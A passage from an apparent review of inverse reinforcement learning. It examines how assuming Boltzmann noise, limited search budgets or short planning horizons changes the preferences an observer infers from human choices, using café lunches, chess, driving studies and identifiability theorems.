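Of the human tests, this one is the closest to inferring what someone wanted, because the models had to identify the color the speaker meant and the researchers knew the answer. The two models performed almost the same. When the researchers grouped the games by the players' skill, the budget model identified 84.0% of the targets and the Boltzmann model 83.9%, a difference of around five rounds in a test set of about 4,700. When they grouped the games by difficulty, the budget model did worse, at 82.7% against 83.5%. A literal model with no reasoning about the other player got 83.3%, which left little room for either model to improve.

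Both models predicted the listener's color choice somewhat better than the literal model did. Of the two, the budget model did better when the games were grouped by skill (83.1% against 82.3%) and worse when they were grouped by difficulty (82.1% against 82.7%).

The inferred budgets made more sense than the fitted values of β. The weakest pairs of players appeared to speak literally, and stronger pairs seemed to mix literal speech with reasoning about the listener. When the games were grouped by difficulty, only the hardest showed signs of such reasoning. We would expect this pattern if people think harder when a plain description isn't enough, but modeling it did not improve the predictions for the difficulty groups.

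### Chess

The third test asks which move a human chess player will make. The model of the player is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × π₀(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the move's estimated value so far, π₀(a | s) is how likely a person would be to play it on instinct, and N counts how often the search has visited the position or tried the move. The second part therefore steers the search toward instinctive moves it has not yet explored much. When the search reaches a new position, it evaluates that position and updates the estimates along the path to it. The budget n is the number of times it does this before choosing a move.

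Jacob and colleagues compared the search budget with the exploration constant c, rather than with Boltzmann noise. Earlier researchers had used c to describe differences between players. A large c keeps a player close to instinct, and a small c makes them rely on what the search has found. Both models assume that players search, but one lets the budget vary between groups and the other lets c vary. The table shows the share of moves each model predicted correctly.

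| Players grouped by | Fitted exploration constant | Fitted budget |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating | 43.77% | 44.17% |
| Opponent's rating | 43.84% | 44.17% |
| Time limit | 43.61% | 44.15% |

The budget model was slightly ahead in every grouping. When players were grouped by their own ratings, the difference was about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. Adding search at all made a bigger difference, since instinct alone predicted 42.06% of the moves and a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64%. The fitted budgets were larger for stronger players, slower games and stronger opponents. The effect of the opponent's strength may partly reflect the player's own strength, because online players usually face opponents of similar strength.

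The chess test also provides little evidence about preferences. The researchers first trained a single value function on about 6 million moves, then kept it fixed while they fitted the budgets. The model assumes that every player wants to win and judges positions in the same way, so groups can differ only in how much they search. If weaker players searched just as long but misjudged the positions they reached, the model might still assign them smaller budgets, which makes it hard to distinguish effort from competence, two factors that are separate in SIPS.

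In the human data, then, the fitted budgets rise and fall in a sensible order, and prediction improves slightly and unevenly. The data don't show that an observer who allows for limited search would reach different conclusions about what people want. Jacob and colleagues also didn't check the fitted budgets against separate measurements of how far people look ahead, which psychologists can get from planning experiments. Kim and colleagues' 2026 model of pedestrians and drivers comes closer to a test of preferences, because it learns one reward function, shared by policies that plan to different depths, and a mix of those depths that varies by state.

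## How the choice of error model changes the inferred preferences

The walker from the first section went into a café that was in view, although a restaurant was open just around the corner. Suppose the walker likes one of the two places better by 1 point, an observer gives even odds on which, and β is 2. Under the Boltzmann model, the walker goes to their favorite with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%, and to the other place 12% of the time. The café visit is therefore about 7.4 times as likely if the walker prefers the café, so the observer's odds that they do rise from even to about 7.4 to 1.

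The budget model adds a 60% chance that the walker stops searching before the restaurant comes to mind. In that case they go to the café whatever they prefer. Otherwise they compare the two places with the same β as before:

P(café | prefers café) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.95

P(café | prefers restaurant) = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.65

For the budget observer, the odds that the walker prefers the café are now only about 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The Boltzmann observer puts the probability at 88%.

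The 60% figure is made up, but much smaller chances also matter. If the search stops early only 10% of the time, the odds are 4.3 to 1. The chance of stopping early, h, limits how much an observer can learn from one visit. A walker who prefers the restaurant still ends up in the café at least a fraction h of the time, so the odds cannot exceed 1/h, however large β is. At 60% the limit is 1.7 to 1. The Boltzmann model has no such limit, and at β = 5 it gives 148 to 1.

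If the walker goes to the restaurant instead, both models give odds of 7.4 to 1 that the walker prefers it, because the walker can go there only after thinking of it. Under limited search, a choice is therefore strong evidence of a preference when the option was hard to find and weak evidence when it was easy to find.

### Several lunches

The models differ more when the walker keeps going back. Over several lunches, the difference also depends on whether the walker draws a new search budget each day or has a fixed one, in which case the restaurant either always comes to mind or never does.

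| What the observer saw | Boltzmann | Budget redrawn daily | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One café lunch | 7.4 to 1, café | 1.5 to 1, café | 1.5 to 1, café |
| Three café lunches | 400 to 1, café | 3.2 to 1, café | 1.45 to 1, café |
| Ten café lunches | 500 million to 1, café | 47 to 1, café | 1.2 to 1, café |
| Three café lunches and one at the restaurant | 55 to 1, café | 2.3 to 1, restaurant | 55 to 1, café |
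| One café lunch, then one at the restaurant with both in view | Even | 5 to 1, restaurant | 5 to 1, restaurant |

With a fixed search budget, a long run of café lunches becomes weaker evidence of a preference for the café as it gets longer. A walker who compared both places and preferred the café would still go to the restaurant by mistake on 12% of days. Ten café lunches in a row therefore suggest that the restaurant never comes to mind. If so, the lunches are not evidence of which place the walker prefers.

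A single restaurant visit changes the inference. If the search budget is fixed, the visit shows that the walker always thinks of the restaurant, so all four lunches were informed choices and the Boltzmann answer is correct. If the budget varies from day to day, the one restaurant visit is stronger evidence of the walker's preference than the three café visits.

In the last row, the walker chooses the restaurant on a day when both places are in view. The Boltzmann observer weights the two lunches equally, so they cancel out. The budget observer gives more weight to the lunch chosen with both places in view.

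These differences would change what a phone assistant does. After three café lunches, the chance that the walker prefers the restaurant is about 0.2% under the Boltzmann model, 24% with a budget redrawn daily, and 41% with a fixed budget. Suppose the annoyance of a suggestion takes 0.05 points from the walker, but the suggestion could gain them up to 1 point if they prefer the restaurant. The assistant should then mention the restaurant only under a budget model.

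### When the Boltzmann model still gives the right answer

The café example compares two particular models. Skalse and Abate worked out in general how far a person can depart from the Boltzmann model before an observer who assumes that model infers the wrong preferences. In their setup, the person turns a true reward function R* into a policy by some process g. The observer assumes the process is f, sees unlimited behavior, and settles on a reward function R_H that explains the behavior, so that f(R_H) = g(R*). Skalse and Abate then ask how well R_H agrees with R*.

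One standard is that R_H and R* have the same optimal policies. When f is the Boltzmann model, this holds if and only if the person takes every action with some positive probability and, in every state, takes the best actions most often:

argmax_a P(a | s) = argmax_a Q(s, a)

The errors can otherwise follow any pattern. For instance, they don't have to become rarer as the stakes rise. Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms could also handle actions the person never takes.

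Suppose a walker prefers the restaurant but thinks of it on only 40% of days. They go to the restaurant on 35% of days and to the café on 65%, so they more often choose the option they like less. After 20 lunches, about 13 at the café and 7 at the restaurant, the Boltzmann observer gives odds of about 160,000 to 1 that the walker prefers the café. An observer with the correct budget model gives odds of 8,000 to 1 that the walker prefers the restaurant. More data of the same kind makes the Boltzmann observer more confident in the wrong answer.

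If the walker forgot the restaurant on fewer than 43% of days, they would go there more often than to the café, and the Boltzmann observer would eventually identify the right favorite. But the observer would still underestimate the preference. If the search stops before the walker thinks of the restaurant on 30% of days, the walker goes there on 62% of days, and an observer who assumes β = 2 infers that the restaurant is 0.24 points better than the café, when it is actually 1 point better. If roadworks then made the walk to the restaurant half a point less pleasant, this observer would recommend the café, even though the restaurant would still be the better choice.

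Skalse and Abate's stricter standard covers such cases because it requires R_H and R* to rank all policies in the same order. Under this standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. If an observer assumes that people are perfectly optimal, no departure from optimality is safe under either standard.

### From the theorem to limited planning depth

Skalse and Abate don't discuss people who plan only a few steps ahead, so this example is an inference from their condition. In the earlier choice between Left (3 points immediately) and Right (10 points three steps later), a person with β = 0.5 who looks one step ahead goes Left 82% of the time. Left is the person's most frequent action but not the best one, so the guarantee fails.

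The Boltzmann observer's mistake is easy to calculate. Solving the formula for the difference in value gives

Q(Left) − Q(Right) = log(0.82 / 0.18) / 0.5 = 3

which is the difference the person saw when they looked one step ahead. The observer takes it for the difference in everything that follows. In general, a person who chooses with probability proportional to exp(β Q_n) looks like a Boltzmann chooser whose true values are Q_n.

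An observer with the wrong error model won't necessarily see a poor fit, because some reward function can always reproduce the behavior exactly, as Rawat and Rust showed. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulation of extreme short-sightedness, the fit was excellent but the inferred rewards were wrong.

Search limits that meet the same condition are less harmful. Someone who makes a few unbiased, equally noisy evaluations of each option still chooses the best option more often than any other. A short planning horizon is also safe wherever the person's guess about what lies beyond it is good enough to rank the best action first. But the guarantee fails if a worse action comes out ahead in even one state.

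### How large the error can be

The inferred reward function can be close to correct even when the guarantee fails. In a companion paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the error on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1. They concluded that even a very mild mistake in the choice model can lead to a very large error.

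Their result about discounting is a striking example. If the observer assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, no error below 0.5 can be guaranteed, and at 0.5 two reward functions have almost nothing to do with each other. To see why, let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′ has no effect on a person with discount factor γ, because the additions cancel from one step to the next. So the observer can't tell whether the person's rewards include them. If the observer uses a different discount factor γ′, the addition becomes

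[γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is harmless under γ′, but the rest acts as an extra reward for reaching s′. Φ can be as large as we like, so this extra reward can outweigh the true reward however close γ and γ′ are.

That worst case requires an extreme reward function. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that a wrong discount factor does no such harm if the observer knows that only one transition has any reward, as when someone has one goal and no other concerns. They also proved that small changes in behavior can produce large errors, but the proof assumes people who hardly care about anything.

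The theorems also apply to an observer who is wrong about where actions lead. This case may be closer to limited search, since a walker who hasn't thought of the restaurant acts much like one who believes the corner leads nowhere.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ and prove that, under certain assumptions,

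average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c reflects how sharply the probability of an action responds to changes in θ. If this bound holds, halving the error in the choice model halves the largest possible error in the rewards. Hong and colleagues also constructed cases in which a tiny error in the choice model makes the inferred rewards badly wrong, but they had to alter the person's behavior at exactly the actions the observer saw.

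The bound may not help much with short-sighted people. For someone who discounts too steeply, Hong and colleagues limit the KL divergence to

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the true one. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.99 and 0.9, this comes to 900. The divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that picks among five at random is only 1.6, so a limit of 900 rules out very little.

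A strict depth limit also seems to violate the theorem's main assumption, though Hong and colleagues don't discuss this case. The theorem requires every action's probability to respond to θ, but a one-step planner's choice probabilities don't change when the reward for going Right rises from 10 to 100.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Suppose one reward function gives the café 0.01 points and the restaurant 0, and another does the reverse. The two are very close by this measure, but an assistant using the wrong one would recommend the wrong place every time.

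Hong and colleagues' experiments partly support their optimism. In three simulated grid worlds, a short-sighted person tended to stop at a nearby reward instead of heading for a better one. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually as the person became more short-sighted. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, which misled an observer who assumed near-perfect control.

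The error in the inferred location fell steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behavior into the assumed model. But this method improves the model by adding the correct behavior to it, so it doesn't show what happens when an observer replaces the Boltzmann model with another plausible model that is also somewhat wrong.

### Assuming the wrong bias, and assuming the right one

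Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared the two kinds of observer directly. They simulated people with a range of biases, so they knew each person's true rewards. One of these biases was the simplest depth limit, under which a person ignores everything past the horizon.

The main tests used 20 small random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored an observer by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that learns nothing and gives all 64 equal probability scores log 64, or about 4.2. Observers that assumed Boltzmann rationality when the person had some other bias scored worse than that, so they would have done better by ignoring the person's behavior.

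In the café case, there are two hypotheses, so an observer who learns nothing scores 0.7. If the walker prefers the restaurant but thinks of it on only 40% of days, the Boltzmann observer scores about 12 after 20 lunches.

In one of Chan and colleagues' grid worlds, a person could reach one reward at the top or another at the bottom. Someone who looked at most four steps ahead could see only the bottom reward and went to it. Under the Boltzmann model, which treats errors as random noise, this choice implied that the top reward couldn't be much better.

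The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the Boltzmann model because the observer used β = 10 throughout instead of fitting β. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β helped with short-sighted people.

In many of the tests, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong amount of it still beat the Boltzmann observer. So did one who mistook a limited horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse. Finding the right type of bias is a separate problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring simple explanations is not enough to recover both the bias and the rewards from the same behavior.

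Chan and colleagues also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one, provided the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, they gave each driver one of four reward functions and varied how far ahead the drivers planned.

| Steps planned ahead | Observer's score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

An observer who learned nothing would score log 4, or 1.386. Drivers who looked seven steps ahead merged roughly the same way whatever their rewards were, so the observer learned almost nothing about those rewards. But drivers who looked three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot about speed. The observer in these tests knew exactly how far ahead the driver planned, which a real observer would not.

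### When no reward function fits

The Boltzmann observer in the Left and Right example finds a wrong reward function that fits perfectly. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* describes the opposite problem, in which even the best combination of rewards, random error and discounting could not capture the behavior of a simulated driver with limited attention.

The observer already knew the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting obstacles. It could add bonuses for driving on ice and for driving on ice between traffic cones, as though the driver enjoyed it. It could also adjust the chance of a completely random action, the discount factor, and β. The simulated driver had crossed two icy patches between cones about equally often. The best-fitting model crossed the first patch, mostly avoided the second, drove more erratically, and sometimes failed to reach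 the goal.

A reward function with a separate score for every position and move could still have matched how often the driver made each move, consistent with the earlier point that some reward function always fits. But the observer could adjust only two rewards, and in practice observers keep reward functions simple so that they apply in new places. One advantage of a simple reward function over a flexible one is that a poor fit can show that something is wrong.

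*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* doesn't test whether modeling attention improves estimates of what drivers want. In the tests that recovered drivers' attention biases, the observer was given the rewards.

### What human judges infer

Researchers seldom know real people's true preferences, so Evans and colleagues asked human judges to interpret the same behavior that their model interpreted. They studied temptation and false beliefs rather than limited search, but the question of which preferences to infer is much the same.

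In one test, a person went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the person took a longer route that avoided a tempting donut shop. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, because someone who goes out of their way to avoid a temptation probably doesn't want to give in to it. The less likely the researchers assumed random errors to be, the higher this probability was.

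Of 50 human judges, 54% also chose the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their model, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Even so, most didn't pick the more frequent choice.

A larger group of 120 judges saw earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café, then rated explanations for single trips. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the person ended up with a donut, and avoiding temptation highest when the person took the long way round. Other judges, who wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, so the earlier trips evidently had a large effect.

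These experiments show that people allow for systematic error when they interpret behavior. They can't show whether the judges were right, because the person in the stories was fictional and had no true preferences to check against.

### Pedestrians and drivers

Kim and colleagues inferred rewards from real people's behavior when crossing roads and overtaking on highways. Letting the planning depth vary raised accuracy by 9 to 10 percentage points over the standard method, which assumes people plan over the full horizon.

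The inferred rewards hardly changed. For each participant, Kim and colleagues calculated how closely the rewards from their method matched those from the standard one, and compared this with how closely repeated runs of a single method matched each other.

| Average correlation between inferred rewards | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| New method against standard method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| New method, repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.87 |
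| Standard method, repeated runs | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Switching methods changed the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did. Both methods also distinguished people's preferences from their behavior. In the crossing task, both sets of rewards favored stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of situation the researchers compared, although the participants waited more often in six of them.

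The training procedure explains part of this similarity. Kim and colleagues' method gives every planning depth the same weight in every state while it learns the rewards. It then fixes the rewards and estimates how the depth varies between states. Letting the depth vary therefore improved the predictions but could not affect the inferred preferences. The researchers also tried learning everything together, but the result predicted people's actions less well.

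Combining several planning depths could have changed the inferred rewards, but it would have little effect on them if each policy has learned to estimate well what lies beyond its planning horizon. A high correlation between the two sets of rewards doesn't rule out a few important differences, and nobody knows which set is closer to what the participants wanted.

Plain imitation still predicted people better than either method, with 68.9% correct in the crossing task and 79.4% on the highway, where a simple rule based on the time left before a collision did equally well. So better prediction alone is not a reason to trust the inferred rewards.

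### Ten road segments ahead

The largest study of this kind, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023), trained on about 110 million trips over a road network with 200 million states. Its method assumes that a driver chooses with some randomness for the first H road segments, taking into account all the possible ways of continuing, and then follows the best remaining route to the destination.

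With H = 1, the method is the action form of the Boltzmann model, and with no limit on H it is the trajectory form, both described earlier. In tests on nine urban areas, the method with H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the standard trajectory form. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the paths within some distance and approximate beyond it.

The gain in accuracy was tiny. With H = 10, the predicted route matched the real one exactly on 50.3% of car trips, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the figures were 55.6% and 55.5%. A more flexible reward function improved accuracy much more, raising the figure for cars from 45.5% to 50.3% with the same kind of planner.

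This is weak evidence about how far ahead drivers think. Rewards beyond the tenth segment still count in full, so the modeled driver isn't short-sighted in the way someone who goes Left for an immediate 3 points is. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so the app had already searched for a route for them.

A reward function can absorb an error unrelated to what people want. In the study, the map wrongly marked a road in Nottingham as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model fit their choices by giving the road a large positive reward. This works well as long as the map stays wrong, but if someone corrected the map and kept the reward, the model might send drivers out of their way to pass the gate.

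### When the choice of model matters

The Nottingham gate and the café pose the same problem for an observer who wants to use the inferred preferences in a new setting. Suppose the walker has had lunch at the café three times, and the restaurant then puts up a sign on the main street that reminds the walker of it every time. The table shows how likely a restaurant visit is at the next lunch under each model.

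| Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 12% | 12% |
| Budget redrawn daily | 12% | 30% |
| Fixed budget | 2% | 43% |

The Boltzmann model and the budget redrawn daily happen to make the same prediction for an ordinary day, although one gives odds of 400 to 1 for the café and the other 3.2 to 1. An observer therefore cannot choose between them by how well they predict the next ordinary lunch, but their predictions differ once the sign goes up.

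Even a correct model of error doesn't guarantee that the inferred rewards will work in a new setting. Skalse and Abate prove that when actions have different effects in the new setting, the right choice model and unlimited data still aren't enough, because several reward functions fit the old behavior equally well and can lead to different actions there.

The choice of error model therefore matters most when a good option is hidden or far away, and when people make the same mistake so often that they usually choose a worse option. It also matters when the observer wants to predict or advise people in a setting where the search is easier or harder than before. The café calculation, Skalse and Abate's condition and the simulations all support this, but none of the human studies tests it by comparing inferred rewards with preferences known in advance.

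The choice of error model matters much less when people can see all their options and judge them without bias, or when something else has done the searching for them, as with the drivers in the Google Maps study. If the café and the restaurant had been side by side, both models would have given the same ratio of 7.4 to 1.

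## Telling a small budget apart from a different preference

In the earlier choice, Left gives a reward of 3 immediately and Right gives 10 three steps later. Suppose someone always goes Left. They may not want the reward on the right, they may want it but discount it heavily because it comes later, or they may not have looked far enough ahead to notice it. Behavior alone can't show which explanation is correct, but a few well-chosen observations can if the observer assumes something about how people plan.

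### Why behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, so it includes the person's biases and search budget. Their observer has the best data possible, a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. This record is the policy π, and the observer looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

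Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy π. The record of choices therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

The observer might respond by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits can have a much shorter description than π. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. For example, the person might want nothing and have a planner that always produces π, or they might be perfectly rational and get one point for doing what π prescribes.

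The explanation we would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported mainly by the fact that people disagree about what counts as rational, so behavior alone doesn't seem to determine the answer.

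Their other objection to simplicity doesn't need the conjecture. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats R the way p would treat −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

so every explanation has a twin with the opposite preferences and the same behavior. The table shows this for a person who looks one step ahead.

| | Ordinary explanation | Negated twin |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for Left | 3 | −3 |
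| Reward for Right | 10 | −10 |
| Planner | Picks the highest total it finds | Picks the lowest total it finds |
| Choice when looking one step ahead | Left | Left |
| Choice when looking four steps ahead | Right | Right |
| Better option for the person | Right | Left |

The twin explanation's program needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the other. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same choices in every situation. But an assistant that believed the ordinary explanation would tell the person about the prize on the right, while one that believed the twin would steer them away from it.

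### Ways around the argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in some languages the correct pair of planner and reward function would be the shortest. But choosing such a language would require already knowing which pair is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages in which operations like negation are short. They also argue that counting a program's running time doesn't help, and that requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex doesn't either, because a pair could use one absurd explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

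A better reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to accept their conclusion and add assumptions. People routinely judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which people can't have learned from observation alone. The two researchers hope that a small set of these assumptions would be enough to infer what someone wants from their behavior.

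A budget model assumes that people try to get more reward rather than less, and that they make mistakes because they stop searching too early. This rules out the possibility that they have the opposite rewards and try to minimize them, and the possibility that they ignore rewards when planning. The observer still has to infer the rewards and the budget, but that is a much smaller problem.

Evidence about how a person reached a decision can also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is playing as if his are stronger. If Alice judged her chances by the cards, she expected to win and probably wants the money. If she judged them by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and probably wants to please him. Knowing what information she used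 would reveal her goal, even though she calls either way. But the observer would have to know what the steps in her thinking mean, which is harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have labels.

### Three people who go Left

Under those assumptions, suppose three people always go Left. The first places no value on the prize. The second values it at 10 but has a discount factor of 0.6, so a prize three steps away is worth only about 2.2 to them. The third also values it at 10 and doesn't discount, but looks only one step ahead.

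| Change to the task | No use for the prize | Discounts it | Looks one step ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize becomes ten times larger | Left | Right | Left |
| Right pays the prize immediately | Left | Right | Right |
| Someone mentions the prize | Left | Left | Right |

Any two of the changes together separate all three people, but no single change does. The larger prize must be something the person can discover only by looking ahead, because announcing it would also give them a hint.

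People may appear to discount delayed rewards because they find them hard to evaluate, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, found that the hyperbolic pattern in people's choices about delayed money grew stronger when the researchers made the choices more complex. Nearly the same pattern appeared in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. Impatience can't explain the pattern in those tasks, so an observer shouldn't assume that a fitted discount rate is part of what someone wants.

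### Varying the difficulty of the search

Comparing easy and hard searches for the same option can show whether and how often a search stops early. Suppose β is 2, and a walker chooses the restaurant over the café on 88% of days when both are in view. The restaurant is better by log(0.88 / 0.12) / 2, or about 1 point. When the restaurant is around the corner, the walker goes there on only 35% of days. If the walker always goes to the café when the restaurant doesn't come to mind, the restaurant comes to mind on 0.35 / 0.88, or about 40%, of those days.

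A sign that reminds people of the restaurant without changing the walk would help rule out a simple dislike of turning corners.

A deadline can also reduce search. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, cutting the search from four steps to one raises the chance of going Left from 3% to 82%. If someone still looks four steps ahead and the deadline only makes them more careless, which lowers β, they should go Left at most half the time. Someone who never wanted the prize would go Left most of the time even without a deadline, and carelessness would make them go Right more often. The deadline must still leave enough time to collect the prize, or it will change which option is better.

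An observer also needs to know how much time the person had. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) used the state in which a simulated person had left a room to infer what the person wanted. In one test, the person had put two apples in a basket. If the observer assumed that this had taken 100 steps, it concluded that the person didn't care much about apples, because they could have collected many more. Assuming too little time left the observer unsure what the person wanted. Overestimating the time did less harm to inferences about what the person avoided, because a vase that stays unbroken for longer is stronger evidence that someone is protecting it.

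### Hints and advice

A hint works best as a test if it tells the person about an option without recommending it. Someone may follow a recommendation out of politeness or because they trust the adviser more than themselves. Enke and Graeber (2021) found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. This fits the idea that some impatience comes from finding the decision difficult. But nervous people might also be more likely to follow advice to be less patient, so a stronger test would offer advice in both directions.

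Asking the walker which places they considered would give more direct evidence. The observer should ask after the choice, because asking about restaurants beforehand could bring the restaurant to mind.

### Several people with the same goal

Comparing people who behave differently can reveal a preference they share. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors, and the observer knows neither. Its example is intensive care staff, who differ in how soon they take patients off ventilators. The paper uses a low discount factor to represent a short planning horizon, so its method doesn't separate discounting from limited search.

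If the agents choose with some randomness, the probability of each of an agent's actions gives the observer an equation linking the rewards to that agent's discount factor and state values. Each new agent adds one equation for every action in every state, but its only new unknowns are its discount factor and one value per state. With enough agents, wrong discount factors should lead to equations that no reward function can satisfy.

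In one of the test problems, agents traded the size of a reward against the chance of getting it, and observing two agents wasn't enough to identify their discount factors. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward function reproduced both agents' behavior exactly. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors in new tasks. With three agents, a reward function could fit the behavior only when the discount factors were the true ones, and this held in all three test problems. The observer in this analysis knew each agent's exact action probabilities, which a real observer would have to estimate.

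Yao and colleagues also found that standard methods don't extend easily to this problem. A simple extension of Ng and Russell's approach could assign the same discount factor to several different agents. Fitting the rewards and discount factors by maximum likelihood could produce estimates that don't reproduce the agents' behavior. Of their two new algorithms, one recovered the order of the discount factors but not their exact values. The other got one of the rewards wrong in the problem described above, where its average error on new tasks was 0.21, compared with 0.009 for the first algorithm. If people want different things, an observer who assumes they share a reward function may wrongly attribute their different preferences to different horizons.

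Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model people's errors at all. Their observer knows only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. Suppose one person goes Left and loses at most 8 points by doing so, while another goes Right and loses at most 1. Then Right is at most 8 points better than Left and at most 1 point worse. Each extra person can narrow this range but never widen it. With enough varied people and accurate limits, the observer can recover the reward functions that explain optimal behavior, even if nobody behaves close to optimally.

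This works whether the errors come from slips or from short searches, but the result depends on the limits assumed for people's losses. If the observer had assumed that the first person lost at most 2 points, they would have ruled out the true difference of 7. It is hard to know how much someone is losing without already knowing what they want.

### Learning how people plan when the goal is known

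Sometimes an observer does know the goal, for instance because the person is playing a game with fixed rules. The observer can learn how the person plans from their behavior in those tasks, then use this to infer what they want elsewhere. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a neural network that learned to plan the way a simulated person does.

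The simulated people moved around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some planned optimally, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged the chance of slipping. Each type also had a noisy version. In one method, the network learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 more. In another, which used no known rewards, it first learned to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted its planning and its reward estimates together.

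The researchers measured how much true reward an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | All types of people | Short-sighted | Short-sighted and noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal planning | 67.0% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 77.0% | 90.8% |
| Learn planning from known goals | 89.5% | 81.0% | 95.6% |
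| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 82.6% | 91.9% |
| Learn both, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The last row shows what happens without a normative assumption. The network could imitate people's actions, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

Learning how simulated people plan helped on average, but it did little when they were short-sighted and made no random errors. The neural network also planned imprecisely. When the simulated person planned optimally, an exact planning method scored 98.1%, while the network that learned from known goals scored 86.9%. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

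Both methods also rely on people planning the same way in similar tasks, which the researchers call a strong assumption. A chess player, for example, may search deeply during a game but hardly at all when choosing lunch.

### Rewards beyond the horizon

An observer who knows exactly how someone plans may still be unable to learn all of that person's preferences. If the person looks only one step ahead and has no choices to make on the way to the prize, the observer can't tell from their behavior in this task how much they value it.

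Skalse and Abate (2025) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They treat a limited horizon as a discount function that gives full weight to rewards within n steps and none to later ones. Like hyperbolic discounting, this can make a person change plans along the way.

Their theorems cover people who foresee such changes and people who don't, with Boltzmann noise added. Suppose the observer wants to use the inferred rewards to advise someone with a different discount function. If the two functions differ at any delay that can occur, then in some environment even unlimited data won't be enough, because for any true reward function, another one produces the same observed behavior but leads to different behavior under the new discount function.

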